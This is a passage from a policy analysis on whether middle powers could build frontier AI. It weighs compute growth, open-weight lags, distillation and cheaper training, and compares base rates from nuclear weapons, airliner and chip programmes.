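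These sums are rough, since even at $8 million a year, 150 researchers would cost $4.8 billion over four years, about half of the $10 billion he sets aside for them. Still, talent is a much smaller obstacle than hardware if money alone can secure it. Leicht worries more about time, because companies are compartmentalising their research, which leaves each recruit knowing less about the whole project, and AI agents are taking over more of the work. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. A newcomer without good agents of its own would be short of labour however many people it hired.

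Meta and xAI show that abundant compute does not guarantee a place at the frontier. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, although it used perhaps half of them to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Abecassis and colleagues attribute Meta's failure to reach the frontier partly to a shortage of leading researchers. Meta had by then begun offering researchers enormous pay packages, but in June 2026 Leicht still described its AI division as troubled by infighting. xAI built the world's leading AI supercomputer, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it and part of its successor to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Neither company has given up, and xAI has been expanding its second site. But as of December 2026 neither is among the leaders, even though both had more chips than any middle power's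 national programme, experienced engineers, and owners willing to lose money.

### Could middle powers do it together?

Leicht agrees with Abecassis and colleagues that no middle power could do this alone. The Blueprint, written by 29 researchers and policy specialists from Oxford and elsewhere, argues that a lasting national programme would need something like a wartime economy, which voters would not tolerate. It proposes a joint programme, which it says could produce frontier models within a few years.

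Abecassis and colleagues point to computing power that Europe already has or plans to build. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the EU intends to build five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each by 2027. Together these would provide more than half a million chips, two and a half times as many as Colossus had in early 2025, though they would be divided among several countries. Abecassis and colleagues do not expect Europe to match American spending. They propose sharing the cost of the first stage of training and betting on research that depends less on scale. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier for less money. But they describe those companies' models as "below but comparable to" the frontier, so the examples are better evidence that Europe could build a near-frontier system than that it could catch up. They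 also concede that keeping pace would probably take significantly more investment.

Leicht has less faith in new methods. He thinks that if a better one exists, a company with more chips and researchers will probably find it first. He would therefore copy the American companies' approach at their scale. He thinks a coalition that did this might, if things went well, have a frontier model within about two years of starting.

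Leicht does not expect any states to attempt such a joint project, concluding that "in the real world, none of this will happen." The likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American protection. Washington could tempt any member away with data centres and exemptions from export controls, or refuse to sell the chips. Leicht thinks Europe and its partners could deter that by threatening to withhold chip-making machines and materials, but this would use up most of their leverage on a single project. Above all, cautious governments would have to risk $500 billion on a technology they still regard as speculative.

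Much of this pessimism is about whether governments would try at all, which has no bearing on p. But some of it is relevant to p, because even after a coalition started in earnest, a member could leave, a government could lose an election, or the chip supply could be cut off before the coalition had a model. The Blueprint's case for feasibility depends on cooperation lasting through such setbacks.

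### From a resource gap to odds

Whether a state can close a gap in compute depends on the minimum scale that a frontier programme needs, how fast that minimum grows, and how fast the state's own compute grows. If the minimum is S and grows by a factor of g each year, while the state has K and grows by a factor of h, the state catches up after T years, where

T = log(S/K) / log(h/g)

If h is no larger than g, a state that starts behind never catches up.

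Suppose a frontier programme needs 1 million H100-equivalents today, somewhat more than xAI had at the end of 2025. Suppose also that a state has 100,000, triples its compute every year, and has funding for four years. After those four years it would have 8.1 million.

| Yearly growth of the minimum | Minimum after four years (million) | Years until the state catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.1 | 3.3 |
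| 2-fold | 16 | 5.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 39 | 12.6 |
| 3-fold | 81 | never |

Recent growth has been at or below the lowest rate in the table. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

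Tripling every year would also be unusually fast for a state. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading public-sector systems they studied grew 1.9-fold a year, while companies' systems grew 2.7-fold. At the public-sector rate, the state would have 1.3 million H100-equivalents after four years, below every minimum in the table.

The state's best hope of catching up is that the leaders slow down, which they may have to do. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80% of the total within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need spending on AI to more than double each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic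 growth. In that case frontier AI would be worth even more, and the state would be even less likely to catch up.

Suppose the government sees a 30% chance that the minimum grows only 1.5-fold a year, and otherwise expects it to at least double each year. The state then has a 30% chance of having enough compute before the money runs out. The examples of Meta and xAI suggest that many well-equipped developers still fall short, so suppose that one in five succeeds. The state's p is then 30% of 20%, or 6%. If the chance that the United States will keep selling it chips is only 50%, p falls to 3%.

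These inputs are guesses, and a more hopeful government could double its estimate of the chance of slow growth to 60%. With a steady supply of chips, p would then be 12%. But the programme would also be very expensive, because this state needs 8.1 million H100-equivalents, and Leicht's 5–6 GW would hold only about 5 million at the efficiency of OpenAI's data centres in 2025. Even if the programme cost only $500 billion, 12% would be about half the chance needed to make it worth starting in the worked example, so the state's chance of reaching the frontier would add nothing to its reservation price.

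## Catching up through open models, distillation and cheaper training

A state can get a good model without matching the leaders' spending. It can download one that someone else has released, train its own on a stronger model's answers, or wait until better methods make training cheaper. Chinese developers with far fewer chips than OpenAI have used all three routes to stay within months of the frontier, though no Chinese developer has taken the overall lead.

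### Downloading an open model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. A latecomer needs chips and engineers to run and maintain it, but doesn't have to train anything. On a widely used index of model quality, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader in September 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The best model that fits on a single server was ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey of developers, projects with open models reached production less often than projects with closed ones, and the most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure.

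In return, the state gets a model that it can run privately and adapt to its needs, and that no supplier can withdraw. This appeals to any government that saw American models become unavailable overnight in June 2026.

But a state cannot tell from the parameters how the developer produced them. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it looked at came with the full recipe for its training data. A state can train its copy further on local languages or government documents, but this will not teach it how to build the next generation. To get that, it has to wait for another release, and developers can stop releasing. Meta and Alibaba both published the parameters of earlier models, yet Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through the companies' own services. The best open models now come from China, so a state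 that relies on them depends on the plans of a few Chinese companies. If those companies closed their models, the state would keep its old copy but fall further behind each month.

### How far behind the open models are

To measure a frontier lag, researchers need a scale on which they can compare old and new models. Single benchmarks make poor scales, since models soon score close to 100% on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and choosing the numbers that best fit the known scores:

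predicted score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, it measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must instead have the higher central estimate, the average lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference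 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and a simpler method. He takes the day a model's parameters became public and finds the first day a closed model had scored at least as high. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, it matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because a follower's lag falls when it releases something and then grows by a day each day until its next release.

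*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models' hacking skills using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on corporate networks. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, compared models on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, used a version of the index built from hacking benchmarks alone.

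| Follower | Measured on | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 93 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
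| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

The longest recent lag comes from the test that was hardest to prepare for. This fits with evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones. Epoch AI mentions this as a limitation of its own figure. AISI's range is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Barry's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, since he used different tests.

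The last row compares China with the United States. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and found when the best American model had last been at or below its level, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum dates from the period before May 2024, when no Chinese model had yet passed GPT-4. By December 2025, when Epoch AI's data end, no Chinese model had overtaken o3, which OpenAI released that April.

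Averages also hide a cycle of leaps and catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the recent history of language models into three eras. Each began when a leading American company jumped ahead by finding a better way to train or use models, which others then worked out and copied. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the current era of AI agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

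Three eras are a small sample for a trend. The measure also makes followers look closer to the frontier than they are, because it times how long they take to match the model that opened the era, and by then the leaders have released better ones. Kimi K2.6, the model that caught up with Opus 4.5, came out on April 20, 2026. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores almost 7 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

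### The gap to unreleased models

All these lags are between models that the public can use. The leaders finish training a model well before they release it, and they never release some models. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Anthropic released its Fable model about 114 days after it finished training Mythos.

The gap between what the two sides actually have is therefore

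true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the measured lag is four months, and the leader holds its model back for 114 days and the follower for one month, the true lag is nearly seven months. Followers' delays are hard to find out but probably shorter, since a company trying to look close to the frontier has good reason to publish quickly. Longer delays can't explain why the measured lag has shrunk, though, because GPT-4 was held back longer than Mythos.

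A state's chance of reaching the frontier depends more on its true lag than on its measured lag. A leader can use an unreleased model in its own research immediately, while its competitors cannot download it, study its behaviour or train on its answers.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which saves much of the expense of discovering what good answers look like. The follower needs access to the stronger model, a reasonably capable model of its own to improve, and enough computing power to train it.

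Distillation can save a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay from 2026, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities and took 3% of the computing power used to train the teacher. But DistilBERT's developers had full access to the teacher, which was tiny by today's standards. A company that can only send questions to a rival's service gets less information to train on.

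A distilled model usually performs somewhat worse than its teacher, and distillation can't begin until the teacher is available. The teacher's owner can also cut off access. Most middle powers face a political obstacle too, because a government programme that broke an American company's terms of use would provoke the country that supplies their chips. The programme could instead use open models whose licences permit distillation, but those are already months behind the frontier.

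How much distillation has helped China is disputed. In a joint warning about distillation in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it has made development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary gives no estimate of how much.

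The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique in AI research. They object to the scale on which these companies use it, and to their use of proxies to get around the American companies' access restrictions.

Knowing that the companies collected billions of tokens is not enough to determine how much they gained. Alibaba trained one of its 2024 models on 18 trillion tokens, and a few billion would be well under a thousandth of that. But a small number of worked solutions from a stronger model, used late in training, could matter far more than their share of the text.

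Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the focus on distillation overlooks training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. Much of today's progress comes from letting models practise in them. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and their followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert gives no figures, but if he is right, blocking distillation would still leave followers a cheap way to keep up.

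Other evidence also suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models when they estimated how fast training is getting cheaper, and still found rapid progress, although they could exclude only the distilled models they knew about. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). A model that had only copied others would be unlikely to beat them, though it might if it combined the strengths of several of them.

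There is no good public estimate of how much longer the Chinese lag would be without distillation. The companies could produce one by training the same model with and without the copied answers, but they have little reason to publish it. Until somebody publishes one, a middle power can't assume that it could repeat China's results by distilling, or that it would do much worse if the Americans managed to prevent it from distilling.

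### Waiting for training to get cheaper

The third route needs no access to anyone else's model. Suppose a leader spends an amount C on training a model, and better methods then cut the cost of reaching the same capability g-fold every year. After t years the cost is C/g^t. A follower with a fraction s of the leader's budget can afford it once 1/g^t has fallen to s, which happens when

t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

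Here g is the yearly fall in cost, whereas in the earlier calculation about compute it was the growth of the minimum scale. If the follower has a hundredth of the leader's budget and costs fall threefold a year, the follower arrives about 4.2 years after the leader.

The answer depends heavily on g, which is hard to measure. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when the method stays the same. They then subtracted this effect from the progress of the best models to find the part due to better methods and data. On their scale, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, and better methods and data add 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families gave very different results,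 and the plausible range for this factor runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls each year, but published estimates of the fall range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch AI's 2026 essay reviews these estimates and calls the evidence shoddy. Its best guess is a tenfold fall each year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range of 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study.

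| Yearly fall in training cost (g) | Lag with a tenth of the leader's budget | Lag with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 50-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

These estimates are for training compute, but chips also improve, so a dollar buys more compute each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an increase of about 1.3-fold a year, which would raise a g of 3 to 3.9 and cut the 4.2 years to 3.4.

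A better-known estimate, made by Epoch AI in September 2026, is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but this is the cost of running a finished model. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes those effects and finds that better algorithms cut the cost of running models about threefold a year. Lower running costs help a country that wants to use AI, but they do not show what training its own model would cost.

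### Why the observed lags are so much shorter

The table gives lags of one to several years for most values of g, but most measured lags are between three and eight months. The difference probably has several causes.

The most successful followers have had more than a hundredth of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh of the 6.6×10^25 FLOP it estimates OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Even at that ratio, the formula gives a lag of just over a year if g is 10, and 2.2 years if g is 3. But Kimi K2.5 arrived less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about 2 points lower.

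Leaders also waste compute, which makes it easier to catch up with them at low cost. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used nearly eight times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and Grok 4 scored lower. Kimi K2.5 outscored Grok 4 within seven months with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and found that even two models from the same company can differ more than fortyfold in efficiency. The formula treats the leader's cost as the lowest possible at the time, but leaders often spend more than they need to.

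The table also assumes that the follower's budget stays the same while it waits. If both sides' budgets grow b-fold a year, and s is the ratio between them on any given date, the lag becomes

t = ln(1/s) / (ln(g) + ln(b))

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the International AI Safety Report. With b at 5, g at 10 and a follower's budget at a tenth of the leader's, the lag is about seven months, which is close to what researchers have observed for China. But a follower has to increase its training compute fivefold every year to stay that close. Some Chinese companies may have managed this for a while, but few governments could.

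Finally, the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall faster than the compute needed to reach a new one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute required to catch up falls sixtyfold each year. The essay considers only models that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any before them, fits a line through those models at each level, and averages the slopes using subjective weights. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by less than seven months. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version thought sixtyfold was too high but agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up, because such estimates ignore distillation and the later stages of training.

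These explanations overlap. A value of 60 for g already includes whatever followers gained from distillation, cheaper training data and tuning for benchmarks, so adding those gains again would double-count them. The value is also based only on companies that caught up. Companies that spent the money and produced nothing notable are missing from the data, and a new state programme could easily be one of them.

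### Getting near the frontier and getting ahead

Cheaper training helps the leaders too. When the cost of training last year's model falls tenfold, a leader can spend the same money on a better one. A follower whose budget remains a fixed fraction of the leader's will stay just as many months behind, and it will fall further behind if the leader's budget grows faster than its own.

Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency gains matter less at the frontier than below it. Between late 2022 and early 2025, the compute used for the best-performing model rose about 5,000-fold, while efficiency gains shared across the field amounted to a factor of 7.5. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50. They conclude that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall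 behind at the frontier, even if they build excellent small models.

Their data stop in March 2025, when developers had only begun to train models heavily on reasoning. According to the Epoch AI essay, models have since improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. This is somewhat encouraging for states short of chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, and a newcomer would have to compete with them for the newest data or wait for it to get cheaper.

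Leaders may also gain more than followers from the same idea. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew from sixfold to 26-fold as training compute rose thirtyfold. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up, and acknowledges that they would do so much more slowly if the leaders kept their advances secret. In that model they still catch up in the long run, provided that some progress is shared, but this may take too long to help a government whose programme has four years of funding.

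Kimi K3 is probably the closest a follower has come to the lead. It beats American models at front-end coding and may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, though they still prefer Fable for their own work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 was well ahead on professional tasks graded by experts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index in November.

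In the formula for the forgone option, these three routes therefore raise q, the chance of producing a near-frontier system, much more than they raise p. They also make near-frontier systems available to everyone, which affects the value of being a few months behind. A government that points to Kimi or DeepSeek as proof that it could reach the frontier is using evidence about q to argue for a higher p. To take the lead, it would have to find the next big improvement itself, which no follower has done in the history that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

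A treaty that stopped the leaders would change this, because the frontier would stand still and t would become the time a follower needs to reach it. A follower with a hundredth of the leaders' budget would need two years if costs fell tenfold a year, which is in line with Scher and colleagues' guess of a couple of years for the next developer. Catching up would take longer if progress slowed because there were no new, stronger models to download or distil. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if training keeps getting cheaper, governments will have to keep lowering their limits on compute, and may eventually be unable to enforce them. A state's p, and with it the price of its restraint, would rise for as long as the halt lasted unless the agreement also restricted research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues' draft does.

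## How often state programmes have caught up in other strategic technologies

No middle power has yet funded a programme on the scale that frontier AI needs, so there is no track record from which to estimate p. The usual substitute is a base rate, the share of similar past attempts that succeeded. For frontier AI, the base rate can range from about 10% to about 60% depending on the reference class, the set of past attempts counted as similar.

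### Counting nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the case with the best counts. Few states have tried to build them, and political scientists have argued for decades over who tried and when. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) found that 31 states had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 had launched one and 10 had acquired weapons they could deliver. The figure of 17 comes from the summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the study. Gudbergsdottir's news item for the Middlebury Institute, where Bleek was a professor, gives 16 and attributes it to the paper's introduction.

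If exploring nuclear weapons counts as an attempt, 10 of 31 states that tried succeeded, or 32%. If only launching a programme counts, the rate is 10 out of 17, or 59% (63% if there were 16 programmes). Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which uses Bleek's data, defines both stages. A state is considering nuclear weapons if its leaders look into whether getting them is possible and desirable, or if it expands its nuclear capabilities without a dedicated programme. It is pursuing them if it has an active programme to acquire them, or to become able to build them at short notice.

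The 59% is the better comparison for p, which is the chance of success for a state that seriously tries. The 32% is lower because it also counts the 14 of 31 states that did not go beyond exploring.

The political scientist Vipin Narang uses a different list. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article about Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, at least 29 states made some effort to get nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build a bomb, and 10 succeeded. Ten of the 19 tried in secret, and Switzer (2024) notes in a review of the book that only South Africa succeeded that way. Researchers agree that 10 states succeeded but disagree about how many tried.

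All these totals combine periods with very different success rates. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 projects that followed a clear decision by top leaders to produce a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. If the start date made no difference, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be only 0.6%, but Hymans could see the results before choosing 1970 as the dividing line.

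| Attempts counted | Attempts | Successes | Base rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that explored a programme | 31 | 10 | 32% | Bleek |
| States that launched one | 17 | 10 | 59% | Bleek |
| States that specifically tried to build a bomb | 19 | 10 | 53% | MIT |
| States that tried in secret | 10 | 1 | 10% | Switzer |
| Dedicated projects begun before 1970 | 7 | 7 | 100% | Hymans |
| Dedicated projects begun since 1970 | 10 | 3 | 30% | Hymans |

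The last row treats Iran as a failure, though Hymans regarded its outcome as open. Leaving Iran out raises the rate to 33%.

### Why the later projects did worse

Building a nuclear bomb should have become easier. Most of the first projects' scientific secrets came out long ago, and a black market sells some of the equipment. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even relatively unindustrialized countries would not find it difficult to build one with government support. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, later wrote that $100 million was enough to become a nuclear power. People who expect cheaper training to bring frontier AI within reach of many states make a similar forecast.

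Hymans blames bad management for the slowdown. In the American, Soviet, British and French projects, political leaders largely let scientists and engineers run their own work. Most later projects took place in developing countries where a single leader could overrule anybody. These leaders interfered in technical questions and preferred flatterers to professionals. The more they wanted a bomb, the more they tended to interfere.

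In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale uranium enrichment plant from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and it received blueprints for a bomb. When Muammar Qaddafi gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium.

China was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise ahead of political loyalty and finished three years early. On the original schedule, the project would still have been running two years later, when Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, which derailed China's nuclear submarine project.

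A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the failures. The states that built a bomb had an average income per head of $3,773 (in 1990 dollars) when they started, compared with $5,520 for the states that failed. Libya's oil wealth probably accounts for part of that gap, but Libya still failed to build a bomb.

Foreign training can also backfire. From the early 1950s, many young Yugoslavs studied at leading Western nuclear laboratories, where they learned that most top scientists disliked weapons work and that their own careers would go better abroad. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers emigrated, including several people President Tito was relying on. Governments that hope to call their AI researchers home could face the same problem, although a well-paid national AI programme would probably be more attractive than Tito's bomb project.

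Other researchers think outside pressure made the later attempts harder. Bell et al. (2023) credit American policy with deterring some states from starting, heavily penalising others, and persuading reluctant governments to join the NPT. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions have worked mainly on states that never began a weapons programme. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, countries that relied on the United States for trade or protection have had too much to lose, and only insulated, inward-looking regimes have gone ahead.

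If Miller is right, the record of three in ten comes from an unusual group of states. A well-connected country might have had better engineers and suppliers, but it would also have faced the sanctions that kept such countries from trying. The historical record can't show which effect would have been larger. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, adds that civil nuclear power makes a hidden weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, so the states with the most relevant experience are also the most exposed to both.

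Researchers disagree about how much controls on equipment and materials have held back nuclear programmes. Carnegie (2010), a think tank's summary of a discussion with two specialists in the nuclear trade, reports that states rarely succeed in building nuclear weapons without outside help, which suggests that cutting off that help should work. But Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) describes a paper by R. Scott Kemp, who thinks policymakers rely too much on restricting access to sensitive technology and underrate what countries can develop without that access. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude that technical controls alone can delay a state from getting a bomb but can't prevent it.

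Hymans answers that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, twenty years after the slowdown began. Western intelligence and international inspectors did not know about Iraq's huge project until the end of the 1991 Gulf War. His answer is a good argument against giving the NPT most of the credit. It is weaker against Miller, because American sanctions threats became credible in the late 1970s and a threat can work without inspections. Bad management also does not explain what happened to Syria's reactor, which Israeli jets bombed in 2007. Narang says President Bashar al-Assad "came within weeks of the finish line" before the bombing.

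Narang's 19 cases also suggest that outside powers strongly affect whether a nuclear weapons programme succeeds. All six large countries that sought the bomb openly and independently got it. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also succeeded, each with a superpower that tolerated or protected its work. Of the ten states that worked in secret without such protection, nine failed. The success of the first six is partly a matter of definition, since Narang reserves the open route for major powers, all of which have the bomb. Switzer regards Narang's theory as a rule of thumb rather than a testable model.

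Management and outside pressure probably both mattered. If management was the main problem, Canada or Germany should do better than three in ten at AI, because they have professional civil services and strong universities. If outside pressure was the main problem, their odds depend on the US government. A data centre that draws several gigawatts is hard to hide, and nearly every middle power would have to buy its chips from American companies, so such a programme would need American tolerance, much as Pakistan's nuclear programme did.

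### Airliners and other civil programmes

Civil programmes usually have to make something that customers will choose over the leader's product, as a frontier AI developer does. Two state-backed newcomers have tried to do this with large airliners, and their results have differed widely. European governments launched Airbus in 1970, and by 2003 it was delivering more aircraft a year than Boeing. China created the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) in 2008. Its C919, a rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, first flew in 2017 and entered commercial service in May 2023.

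COMAC had delivered 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level*, 2026). It delivered only 15 in 2025, against an earlier target of 75, as Wain-Williams reports for a Chinese business school. European pilots were finishing their test flights in July 2026, but Chen found in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (2026) that nobody could yet say when Europe might certify the plane.

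Whether COMAC looks much more expensive than Airbus depends on how cost is measured. CSIS's *China’s COMAC*, a 2020 analysis from a Washington think tank, estimated COMAC's state-related support at between $49 billion and $72.1 billion, while the World Trade Organization found that Airbus had received $22 billion. But most of COMAC's total is loans and bonds, and the higher figure assumes that borrowing continued at the same pace after 2016. Jamestown Foundation's *Comac’s Homegrown Aircraft Goes Global* points out that COMAC's accounts show losses of only $3 billion, so it has probably used far less than it could have. In 2021 RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, put the cost of the C919 at over $20 billion. On that figure, the Chinese programme had cost about as much as Airbus had received in aid, so it isn't clear that China got less for its money.

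COMAC also depends heavily on foreign companies. Of the C919's 82 main suppliers, CSIS counted only 14 from China, and half of those were joint ventures with foreign firms. The foreign suppliers helped COMAC fit the parts together, which it might not have managed alone, but their governments can now slow COMAC down. ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC* reports that the US Commerce Department has begun to limit how many parts it licenses for shipment to the company. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* attributes a 35% fall in deliveries to trade tensions that restricted access to Western engines and avionics.

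In 2020 CSIS thought COMAC was falling further behind. Its C919 entered service less than three years later, so COMAC was closer to a working product than that assessment implied. The plane still arrived 35 years after the A320, and an industry analyst quoted by RSIS found no new technology in it. This near-frontier result is better evidence for a high q than for a high p.

Other well-known efforts have had very different results. The sums below are rough, and some are subsidies while others are loans, investments or whole budgets.

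| Effort | Goal | Public money | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Compete with American airliners | $22 billion in aid | 1970–2003 | Overtook Boeing in yearly deliveries |
| COMAC's C919 | Compete with Airbus and Boeing | Access to $49–72 billion | 2008– | In service, in small numbers |
| South Korea's Nuri rocket | Reach orbit with a home-built rocket | About 2 trillion won | 2010–2022 | Succeeded on its second launch |
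| Taiwanese chipmaking | Build an advanced chip industry | Nearly half of TSMC's founding capital | 1976–late 2010s | TSMC took the lead |
| South Korean memory chips | Catch up with Japan and the United States | Cheap credit and joint research | 1983–early 1990s | Samsung became the largest producer |
| Chinese advanced chips | Replace foreign suppliers | About $95 billion in three state funds | 2014– | Still behind TSMC |
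| Japan's Fifth Generation project | Build a new kind of computer for AI | Over ¥50 billion | 1982–1992 | Prototypes, but no commercial success |
| France's Plan Calcul | Create a French computer industry | Subsidies and state orders | 1966–1975 | Its main company merged with Honeywell's French arm |
| Quaero | Build European search technology to rival Google | About €100 million in French aid | 2005–2013 | Useful research, but no rival to Google |
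| Chinese electric vehicles | Lead a new car industry | Over $200 billion | 2009–mid-2020s | China became the leading producer |

Five of these ten programmes reached their goal, but 50% is not a base rate. People remember spectacular successes and embarrassing failures, so lists like this one contain too many of both. Calculating a base rate would require counting every comparable programme, including those that governments closed early with little publicity.

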